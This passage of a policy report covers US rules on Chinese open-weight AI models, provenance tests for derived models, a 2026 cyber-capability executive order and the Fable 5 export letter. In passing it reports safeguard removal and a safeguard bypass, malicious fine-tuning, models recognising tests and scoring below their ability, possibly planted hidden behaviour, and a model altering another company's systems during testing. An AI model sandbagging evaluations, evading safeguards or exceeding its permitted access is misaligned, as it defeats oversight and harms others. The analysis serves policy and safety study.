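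Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support and runs them on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another, fine-tuned version summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing for the models and has no contract with it, so its spending would not reveal that it uses a Chinese model. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models".

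DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Use on this scale is probably typical of a wider trend. According to the committees, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model website over the preceding year.

No federal rule stops these companies from using Chinese models in their own businesses. That could change if they worked for the government. Suppose a defence contractor used Composer 2 to write software for the Pentagon. Section 1532 would not automatically forbid this, because Moonshot is not DeepSeek and nothing in the committees' account connects Moonshot with High Flyer. But if the Secretary issued guidance against Moonshot's AI, the contractor would have to work out whether Composer 2 was still Moonshot's or had become Anysphere's.

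Under the EU's one-third rule, Anysphere would become the provider of Composer 2 if it had added enough compute. That would not satisfy the House committees, which are concerned that an altered model keeps some of the original's behaviour. Composer 2 would still have a Chinese base however much training Anysphere did.

### Disclosure and federal contracts

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the committees' 12 recommendations. They would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the contract ban would also cover federal systems and allow narrow waivers. The committees also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and to support American open-weight models, since companies choose Chinese ones largely because they are cheap, adaptable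 and good enough.

To make origins easier to trace, the committees propose a standard for documenting provenance and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product. Cursor's customers could have learned about Kimi from such a list. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency and its G7 partners published guidance on what the list should contain, but following it is voluntary, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

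The Trump administration has considered a simpler form of disclosure. Officials at the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The aim was to discourage use of the models without formally restricting it. Moolenaar welcomed the idea, but it was unclear whether it had much support within the administration.

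A disclosure rule is milder than a ban, and it would put the duty on the companies most likely to know which models their products are built on. But it would still need to define a Chinese model. Thomson Reuters also uses Qwen, and a spokesperson said the company had "substantially retrained" it. A rule could require disclosure of every Chinese model a product derives from, however distantly. This would be simple, but it would eventually cover products that retain little of those models. Or the rule could exempt models that a company has substantially changed, but companies would then dispute what "substantially" means, much as chemists do when comparing molecules.

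The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the federal government. Its AI contract clause of October 2026 includes foreign-control requirements that a main contractor normally has to pass on to its suppliers. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contractors need not do this for fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. Models with only published weights get no such exception. A company that fine-tuned Qwen and published all of its own work would probably not qualify, because it could not publish Alibaba's training data.

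This is a sensible compromise if the concern is that a model hides something, since outsiders can inspect how a fully open model was made. It does less to address concerns about relying on Chinese companies for future versions.

### How much origin says about risk

The committees' first argument for acting on a model's origin is that tests can miss some behaviour. They cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. An ordinary coding test would not include such prompts. If a developer, or a government with power over it, can build in behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, a buyer has reason to ask who made the model as well as how it performed. A customised version may keep the behaviour, because a company that fine-tunes a model for customer support has no reason to train it on sensitive political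 subjects.

The experiments in which a student model picked up a hidden trait from a closely matched teacher give this argument some support. But the insecure code that the committees cite shows only that a model's weaknesses can depend on its origin, not that anybody planted them. They could be an unintended side effect of training a model to avoid certain subjects, for example.

A model's origin also matters because companies can come to depend on its developer. The chairmen note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. No test of a model's behaviour could reveal this risk. But the companies' own experience suggests that the Huawei comparison exaggerates it. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system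 could take up to six months, but said it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. If a developer withdraws the next version of a model, a company can also keep running the weights it has already downloaded. Its product would still work, though it would miss out on improvements, which matters in a fast-moving field.

Several of the risks that officials cite do not depend on who developed a model. In its order against DeepSeek, DHS relied heavily on the company's servers in China, its collection of users' personal data and flaws in its iPhone app. None of these affects a contractor that runs the weights on its own machines, and the House committees accept that running Chinese models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. DHS also warned that the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, which would be a risk wherever they ran, but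 it gave more evidence about the app. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia made the general objection in comments on the GSA's draft clause, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Nvidia has a commercial interest in wide use of open models, since it develops some and sells the chips they run on, but the point is sound for risks to data.

The committees cite an assessment that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, can build complete cyberattacks without human help. They also cite a test in which removing the model's safeguards cut its refusals from about 95% of requests to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. These findings are alarming because of what attackers could do with the model, but barring federal contractors from using it would not stop attackers, who do not need federal contracts. An American open-weight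 model with the same abilities would be equally dangerous, yet none of the rules in this section would cover it.

The committees argue that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and they cite a September 2026 advisory in which three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. If they are right, some Chinese models descend partly from American ones, and a law that followed every line of descent would classify them as both Chinese and American. Section 1532 avoids this by classifying models only by their developer. This is workable, but it means that "origin" refers more to who controls a model than to where its abilities came from.

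Origin is therefore a reasonable test when the concern is a developer's control, such as hidden behaviour or dependence, but a poor one when the concern is what any user could do with the model. Government purchasing mostly raises the first concern. A government can also refuse a supplier out of distrust, without having to prove that each product is harmful, and a refusal harms the supplier far less than a criminal conviction would. The argument for extending a ban to private companies is weaker, and the committees did not need it to support their recommendations on federal contracts.

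### Comparing two sets of weights

A descent test can only work against a dishonest or careless supplier if somebody can check where a model came from. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a provenance test that compares models' weights. It relies on the order of units within a layer being arbitrary, since swapping two units along with all their connections does not change what the network computes. There is no reason for two models trained separately from random weights to have similar units in the same positions, but a fine-tuned copy inherits the positions from the original.

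The researchers measure how similar two models are, then shuffle the units of one model many times and measure the similarity after each shuffle. If they make T shuffled copies and k of them are at least as similar to the other model as the unshuffled one was, then

p = (1 + k) / (1 + T)

If none of 999 shuffled copies is as similar as the original, p is 1/1,000. For two independent models, the probability of a result that low is at most one in a thousand. This holds whatever data the developers used, so training on the same internet text would not by itself make two companies' models appear related.

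Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and identified every related pair, including pairs in which one model had undergone long fine-tuning. This is a very good result, but a perfect score on such a small sample does not prove that the tests never miss a related model.

The exact probabilities depend on assumptions about the architecture and the training procedure. For cases where those assumptions do not hold, the researchers designed a second test that matches units by how they respond to the same inputs. This test does not guarantee an exact error rate, but in their experiments it reliably separated related from unrelated models, even across different architectures. For example, Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down the larger Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which parts of the smaller model came from the larger one. The test still detected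 a relationship after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

A similarity score is easy to dispute without a baseline of this kind. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI published a paper claiming an "extraordinary correlation" between Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, and concluded that Huawei had probably built its model from Alibaba's. Huawei's laboratory denied this. A high correlation means little unless we know how high it would be for two unrelated models, just as a Tanimoto score means little without an agreed cut-off.

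### Comparing outputs

Checking whether one model derives from another by comparing their weights requires access to both sets. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, but Anysphere keeps Composer 2's private, so a customer or rival could not run the test without Anysphere's help. A government agency could demand the weights as a condition of a contract, but everyone else would have to rely on the models' outputs.

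*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for whether one model is derived from another. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspected derivative, its suspected parent and a group of unrelated models, then compares the answers. If the suspected derivative's answers match the suspected parent's significantly more often than they match the unrelated models', the test classifies it as a derivative.

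They tried this on two collections with more than 600 models. The test achieved a precision of 90–95%, meaning that 5–10% of the models it classified as derivatives were not, and a recall of 80–90%, meaning that it missed 10–20% of the real derivatives. The largest models tested had 4 billion weights. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion, or 250 times as many, so the error rates may differ for the models that matter most to a government.

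Precision also depends on how common derivatives are among the models tested. Suppose an agency screens 1,000 products, of which 20 contain a banned model, with a test that detects 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 7% of other products. It will correctly flag 17 products and wrongly flag about 69, so only about a fifth of the flagged products will contain a banned model. An output test is therefore more useful for deciding which suppliers to question than for proving a violation.

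A later method can give much stronger evidence from outputs alone. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used the fact that a language model tends to remember best what it saw late in training. If a developer shuffled its training data at random, a derivative of its model should favour the examples that came last, while an unrelated model would do so only by chance. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with between 1 billion and 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong pattern arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million.

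This method needs a record of the original training data and its order, which is available for the fully open models in the study. Moonshot and Alibaba have not published theirs, so an American agency could not use the method to trace derivatives of Kimi or Qwen without their cooperation. Bans are often aimed at the developer that could most easily prove a model's descent.

### What a positive result would prove

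Tests can still link a model to its source after most of the changes companies ordinarily make. Weight-based tests have detected relationships after extensive fine-tuning, partial retraining and the removal of parts of a model. Output-based tests are less reliable and depend more on how much a modification has changed the model's answers. None of the three studies establishes how well its method would work against a well-resourced company determined to hide a model's origin, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

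A student model trained by distillation inherits none of its teacher's weights if it starts from fresh random ones. A weight-based test would correctly classify the two models as independent. Whether a law should also treat them as independent depends on whether legislators care about copied weights or acquired abilities.

For copied weights, whether one model was derived from another is a better question for a court than whether the two are substantially similar, the question that divided the chemists in the XLR-11 trial. Whether Anysphere started from Kimi's weights has a yes-or-no answer, and an expert witness can give the error rate of a test for it. Experts may dispute that rate, but further experiments could resolve the dispute.

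A positive test would not always settle the legal question. A weight-based test of Thomson Reuters' retrained Qwen would very probably be positive, because such tests are designed to detect any inherited weights. But no provenance test can determine whether Thomson Reuters changed the model enough to become its developer, so statutes that use the phrase "developed by" need a rule for deciding that.

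Company records may be more useful than statistics for most purposes. Anysphere's own technical report helped the House committees establish what Composer 2 was built on. An agency could require suppliers to declare which models they started from. It could then use an output test to choose which declarations to check, and ask for the weights or training records when the test result conflicted with the declaration. Suppliers could correct honest mistakes, but any that had lied would risk a claim under the False Claims Act.

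## The 2026 US order that defines models by cyber capability

In June 2026 the US government adopted a definition that covers any model good enough at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, regardless of who made it or how much compute its training took. Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted two models by name, an approach that doesn't cover equally dangerous models from other developers.

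### How the order defines a covered model

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, makes that decision after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers, the civilian cybersecurity agency and the Pentagon.

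The order contains no compute figure, minimum number of weights or list of developers. Its test is therefore more purely functional than that of the 2023 order, which also required a model to have tens of billions of weights. It is also narrower, because its test covers only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The order also omits the 2023 provision on models that someone could easily modify to become dangerous.

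The order specifies what kind of ability officials must measure and leaves them to choose the tests and the passing score. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order itself does not define "covered frontier model". IAPS, an AI policy think tank, said the order left unanswered the consequential question of which systems will qualify.

A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days and then work with them to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because that period comes before the release to partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing of new models.

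Being covered can also bring a model more users. The order tells the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Schedule I, by contrast, exists to keep drugs away from people. The NSA's threshold is meant to identify models the government wants to examine early and give to defenders before attackers get similar ones.

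### What is known of the framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it did not publish the text, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the document with companies the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source summarised the definition as the government telling developers "you know what I mean". Attendees could not scan or photograph the text, so companies have had to rely on memory, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added in September.

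These accounts come from anonymous sources, and the classified threshold may be much more exact than the framework's wording. If the accounts are right, the framework adds two conditions to the order. "State-of-the-art" is a moving standard, like the one in the EU AI Act. The closed-source condition depends on how a company releases a model, not on how well the model can hack.

The framework also states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models once developers have released them. This limits only the framework, so Congress or another agency could still restrict such models under other powers. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

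The exemption has an odd effect on derivative models. If a company downloads an open model, trains it further and keeps the new weights private, the result is a closed model, which could be covered even though the original is not. Cursor made Composer 2 this way, although nobody has reported that the government considers it a covered model.

Under the reported security terms, a company would restrict its own employees' access to the model during the review, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release.

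On 1 September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Two weeks later the government had handed over 132 pages, but almost everything of substance was blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In mid-October the public still did not know which models the framework covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

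### The letter that named Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the same month as the order, the Commerce Department restricted two models without using any definition. Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from wide release because of the model's hacking ability. On 9 June it released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) noted that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

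In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. Amazon had warned the government about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and this bypass seems to have prompted the letter. Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this argument, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

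On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes Fable 5 as the weaker model. Releasing the stronger model first makes sense if the government cared mainly about who would use each one, since Fable 5 was for the general public. Under a test of capability alone, the government would have released Fable 5 first. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

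The legal basis was new in several ways. The department often sends companies private notices called "is informed" letters, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that these usually concern sales of chips or chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had not previously treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as a controlled technology. The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export, contrary to three advisory opinions that were still on the department's website. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to have the letter set aside.

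### What a name can do that a definition cannot

A name leaves no doubt about which original models a restriction covers. Anthropic knew that Fable 5 was restricted and its older models were not, without running a benchmark or adding up its compute. Naming is also fast, because the government can act before it has worked out a general rule. The DEA must give 30 days' notice even for a temporary ban on a drug, whereas Anthropic had to comply with Lutnick's letter as soon as it arrived. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and had not needed to.

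But a name gives other developers no guidance. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the dangerous capability was unique to these models, whether unrestricted open-weight models shared it, and whether the department had tested every model against the same standard. Anyone writing a definition would have had to answer such questions first. The order also bound only one company, whereas a drug schedule binds every seller.

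Derivatives are another difficulty, as they are for any list. Naming Fable 5 does not settle whether a fine-tuned version, or a smaller model distilled from it, would also have needed a licence. Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the scope of the controls, so he could have added such a model later, but only if he knew about it.

Mayer Brown suggests that the department could eventually publish a control based on the technical features that made these models worrying. This would replace a list of two named models with a definition, much as the DEA moved from listing fentanyl's relatives individually to describing the whole class. Writing the definition would be harder for officials than it was for the DEA, because they would have to describe an ability to hack rather than a chemical structure, and the order makes the test for that ability classified.

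### A threshold developers cannot see

Because the threshold is secret, a developer planning a model cannot check whether the model will meet it, as it could with a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Officials will share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some companies will probably know more than others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. Companies that officials did not invite to the August meeting had to learn about it from the press. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics worry the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

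A secret definition would be much worse than a vague one in a criminal law, but the order sets no penalty for ignoring it. A developer can also ask for a ruling before release, which nobody selling an unlisted drug can do. In principle, these two features answer most of the objection about notice.

The June letter undermined both. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. If that is true, Anthropic asked first, got permission and still had to withdraw its model three days after launch. The letter did not rely on the order, but a company deciding how far to trust the voluntary process will probably consider what happened to Anthropic.

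There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. If developers had them, they could train a model to score just below the threshold. Even honest developers might accidentally include published questions in their training data, and the scores would then reflect what the model remembered rather than how well it could hack. Some questions might also reveal flaws in real systems that the NSA would not want to make public.

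These reasons apply much less to the rest of the definition. Officials could disclose which skills they measure and roughly how well a model has to perform, just as examination boards publish a syllabus and a pass mark but keep the questions secret. An enemy would learn little from that. The order doesn't classify the framework. A White House official briefly defended withholding it, telling Axios that unclassified material is not necessarily something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that outsiders will not learn what the criteria are, who the trusted partners are or even which companies are involved.

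Administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Without published reviews, nobody outside government can check whether officials treat similar models alike.

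### What testers fail to find

Even a well-designed capability test is better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a test system clearly has the ability, but one that fails may lack it or may have failed because the testers gave it poor tools, too little time or the wrong instructions.

The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose a model completes a certain attack with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is

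P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, testers who let the model try ten times have a 9.6% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. With 500 attempts, the chance is 99.3%. The same model could therefore look harmless or dangerous depending on how many attempts the testers allow. Attackers may not get 500 attempts at a bank's live system before someone notices, but they can often practise on their own copy of the software. A benchmark has to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed, because each of these affects which models meet the threshold, just as the passing score does.

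The testing of Fable 5's safeguards illustrates the asymmetry, because thousands of hours of failed attempts to defeat them did not prove that there was nothing to find. Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent those hours between them. None found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, but officials learned of a narrower bypass within days of the launch. The testing covered safeguards, not raw ability, and the bypass may have been as minor as Anthropic maintains. Anthropic had also warned at the launch that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant.

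Officials also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on. The 2023 order ignored safeguards, and so does the European Commission, but Executive Order 14409 refers only to a model's capabilities. If the NSA left the safeguards on, a model below the threshold could move above it when somebody published a bypass, even though its weights hadn't changed. Testing with the safeguards off would give more stable results, but it would treat a carefully protected model like an unprotected one.

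Models increasingly recognise tests, so a low score could also mean that a model performed below its ability. Testers can reduce this problem by training the model to do the task as well as it can, which is more reliable than just prompting it to.

Compute is still not a better definition, because it measures hacking ability even less directly than a capability test does. But regulators who use such a test should treat a low score as a probable underestimate and leave some margin for what the testers missed.

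### Developers who do not submit

The review is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The threshold is also secret, so a small company may never realise that it has a model to submit. The order ties government access to a company's plans to release a model to partners, so it does not clearly cover a model that a company keeps for its own use, even if employees could do damage with it or the model could do damage itself.

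The framework's most obvious omission is foreign developers. It exempts the leading Chinese models because they are open-weight, and their makers have little reason to volunteer anyway. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. He regards Chinese models as a separate dispute over access and government purchasing.

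The case for voluntary review is partly practical. No statute requires developers to submit models before release, and an executive order cannot create a general licensing system without authority from Congress. A voluntary scheme could start within two months. It may also produce better information, since a cooperating developer can explain how its model works and help testers draw out its full capabilities. If only a few companies can build the most capable closed models, and all of them take part, the scheme covers most of the models it was designed for.

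They have reason to agree. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. A broad launch followed government approval in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the threat of export controls has made the programme voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion.

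They are probably correct about the large American laboratories. This pressure makes voluntary review more effective, since few companies would risk losing a product overnight. But it works best on companies already talking to the government, and worst on foreign developers and small firms that officials have never heard of. It also removes a main advantage of voluntary review, because a company that fears punishment has less reason to be frank about what its model can do.

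### Versions that nobody has tested

A test result applies only to the version that officials tested. The developer may then train the model further, connect it to new tools or let it run for longer on each problem, and any of these can make it better at hacking. The request for versions close to release helps with changes made before launch but not with later ones. The order sets no rule for when a developer should resubmit an updated model.

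The developer of a closed model controls the weights, can monitor what customers do, and can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did. Anyone can make a new version of an open-weight model without telling the developer. The framework therefore covers the models for which a test before release is most informative. One could defend that as a sensible use of testers' time, but it doesn't address the harder problem of open-weight models, for which such a test is least informative.

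*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) rejects the exemption for open-weight models. When Meta tested the safety of its closed model Muse Spark 1.1, the model altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt the newer model from the same scrutiny just because people will be able to download it.

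He considers the objection that testing an open model is pointless because criminals will use a version without its safeguards. He answers that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. That is true, but it is a better argument for building safeguards than for relying on a test of them. If a version without safeguards will exist within days, testers need to know what that version can do.

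### Testing the worst version first

The best answer to this problem is to make the dangerous version before anyone else does and test it. OpenAI tried this in August 2025, before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They also trained it not to refuse requests, so that refusals would not lower its scores.

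The researchers then compared the altered models with o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time, and with other companies' open-weight models. Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3 in both fields. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety policy, at which it requires stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss increased the biological ability available to the public slightly at most. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

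This method gives a more useful definition of capability. Let S(M′) be the score of a version M′ on a test of dangerous ability. A regulator could then define the capability of the original model M as

C(M, B) = the highest S(M′) among all versions M′ that someone could make from M for a cost of at most B

The 2023 order used the word "easily" without a number, and B supplies one. If the regulator set B at $1 million, a developer would know roughly how hard it had to try to make its own model dangerous. The test result would also cover in advance every fine-tuned version that costs less than B to make, so nobody would have to find and test thousands of copies.

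But no one can measure C exactly. A study such as OpenAI's provides only a minimum, because it tests the best version its own researchers managed to make. OpenAI's staff had more skill and better equipment than most criminals, so the estimate is fairly cautious for ordinary misuse but less reassuring about a hostile government. The cost of the same improvement also falls over time, while published weights remain available indefinitely. A model that needed $10 million of extra training to become dangerous in 2025 might need a tenth of that a few years later.

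Comparing each new model only with existing ones can hide a gradual increase in danger. If each open model is slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer could truthfully report a marginal increase, yet the total after ten releases might be large. The study's conclusion is stronger because it also used a fixed standard, OpenAI's "High" level, which avoids this problem. But OpenAI set that standard itself, judged its own results and wanted to release the model. Outside experts reviewed the method, which helps, though testing by an independent group with access to the weights would be more convincing.

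Removing a model's refusals, as in the test of Zhipu's model that the House committees cited, is cheaper than malicious fine-tuning but more limited. It shows how willing the altered model is to answer. Malicious fine-tuning also adds ability, so it comes closer to what a determined attacker would have. If officials extend the framework to open-weight models, they will need tests that use malicious fine-tuning, because they could learn very little about the versions other people make from a score for the version the developer uploads.

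## Whether a fine-tuned or distilled model can escape these rules

Most of the AI rules described so far use training compute, at least as a first test. They work only if nobody can make a model much more dangerous without using much more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated in 2025 how far four techniques undermine that assumption: fine-tuning an existing model, using it to help train a new one, enlarging it, and letting it use more compute when it runs.

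### How capability can rise below a compute line

For fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the smallest amount of extra training that would reliably produce a general improvement. They measured general ability by test loss, the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. In the data they used, loss varied by about 1% through chance, so they required a fall of 2%. They also relied on a published scaling law in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. If a developer adds a fraction x of the original compute, a 2% fall requires

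(1 + x)^(−0.15) = 0.98

The solution is x = 0.144, or 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%.

This is the smallest change that a general test could detect, but smaller changes may still matter. The scaling law describes training on general text, whereas people usually fine-tune a model for a particular purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge this difference and cite one method that greatly improved scores on certain tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. In a 2026 experiment by Morris and colleagues, training just 13 numbers raised a model's mathematics scores, which also suggests that narrow abilities can improve long before general loss does.

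Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model can reduce the compute needed by up to about tenfold. The best support comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In one experiment, a student model guided by expert teachers matched a model trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. The evidence on distillation is weaker because much of it concerns size, and a smaller student is not necessarily as good as its teacher. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. When they compare language models with equal performance, the best distilled ones needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Tenfold is therefore better treated as an upper estimate than as a typical one.

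In model expansion, a developer copies the weights of a small trained model into part of a larger one and then trains the larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate, based on several studies, that this saves 20–76% of training compute. Most of those studies used language models that are tiny by current standards, such as BERT and GPT-2, and the 76% figure comes from an image model.

All these estimates date from before 2025, and Pistillo and Villalobos warn that most of the underlying experiments were not designed to measure compute savings. More recent evidence suggests that the general problem is growing, but doesn't give better figures for each technique. In 2026, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn pointed to new architectures that need less training. One of them, Griffin, performed about as well as standard transformers after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. By the rule of thumb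 C ≈ 6 × N × D, a model of the same size would then need less than a sixth of the compute. Such improvements also help developers who train from scratch, so a fixed threshold misses more models over time even if nobody copies anything.

### Compute at the time of use

A model can also perform better if it reasons for longer, or if it attempts a problem many times and submits the best answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. The benefit then levels off for most tasks, but it continues in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times the normal inference compute can replace a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase in training compute.

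They doubt that many developers would use this to avoid regulation, because it makes every request more expensive. Their own rules of thumb can be used to check that argument. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally needs about 10^11 FLOP for each token it generates, and one trained with 10^26 needs about 10^12. Suppose the smaller model can match the larger one by using 1,000 times its normal amount, or 10^14. The total compute for training each model and then generating n tokens of answers is

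smaller model: 10^24 + 10^14 × n

larger model: 10^26 + 10^12 × n

The totals are equal when n is 10^12 (a trillion) tokens. A company with millions of customers would soon exceed that, so it would do better to train the larger model. But an attacker who wants one working cyberattack needs far fewer tokens, so the cost per request does little to prevent that kind of misuse.

*Beyond Training* describes how developers surround models with software that lets them use tools and remember earlier steps, and how they compress capable models until they run on consumer hardware. Neither change adds to training compute. The paper rates 20 ways of governing a model in use, such as identifying customers, counting their tokens and limiting how fast they can send requests. Commercial providers already have the basic technology for 15 of them. However, the paper rates none as adequate against a capable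 state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove the controls inside a model, leaving only those on the platform, which don't apply to someone who runs open weights at home. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, although a second person rated seven of the methods and agreed exactly on five.

A legal definition can cover changes made to a model after training without measuring compute. According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 1047, one version of the bill defined a "post-training modification" as a change to a covered model's capabilities "by any means". Its examples included providing access to tools, removing safeguards and combining the model with other software.

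### One base model and three derivatives

The gaps are easier to see in a single example. Suppose that DeepSeek publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and that this figure is public. An American company that has never trained a frontier model makes three derivatives:

- a fine-tune that uses 10^23 FLOP;
- a version with 4 × 10^25 FLOP of further training;
- a student that starts from random weights and uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute for generating its training data.

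The company keeps the new weights and data private and sells all three products in California and the EU. This example uses DeepSeek as the developer so that section 1532, the defence ban, can apply.

In the table, a derivative "escapes" a rule if it would trigger no duty or restriction on the American company under that rule. Unqualified answers are clear from the rule's wording and the arithmetic.

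| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Fine-tune (10^23) | Further training (4 × 10^25) | Student (5 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | In force | Probably escapes | Probably escapes | Arguable |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Escapes, but the original developer has duties | Covered | Probably escapes |
| SB 53 | In force | Probably escapes | Probably escapes | Escapes |
| 2025 export rule | Repealed | Escapes | Arguable | Escapes |
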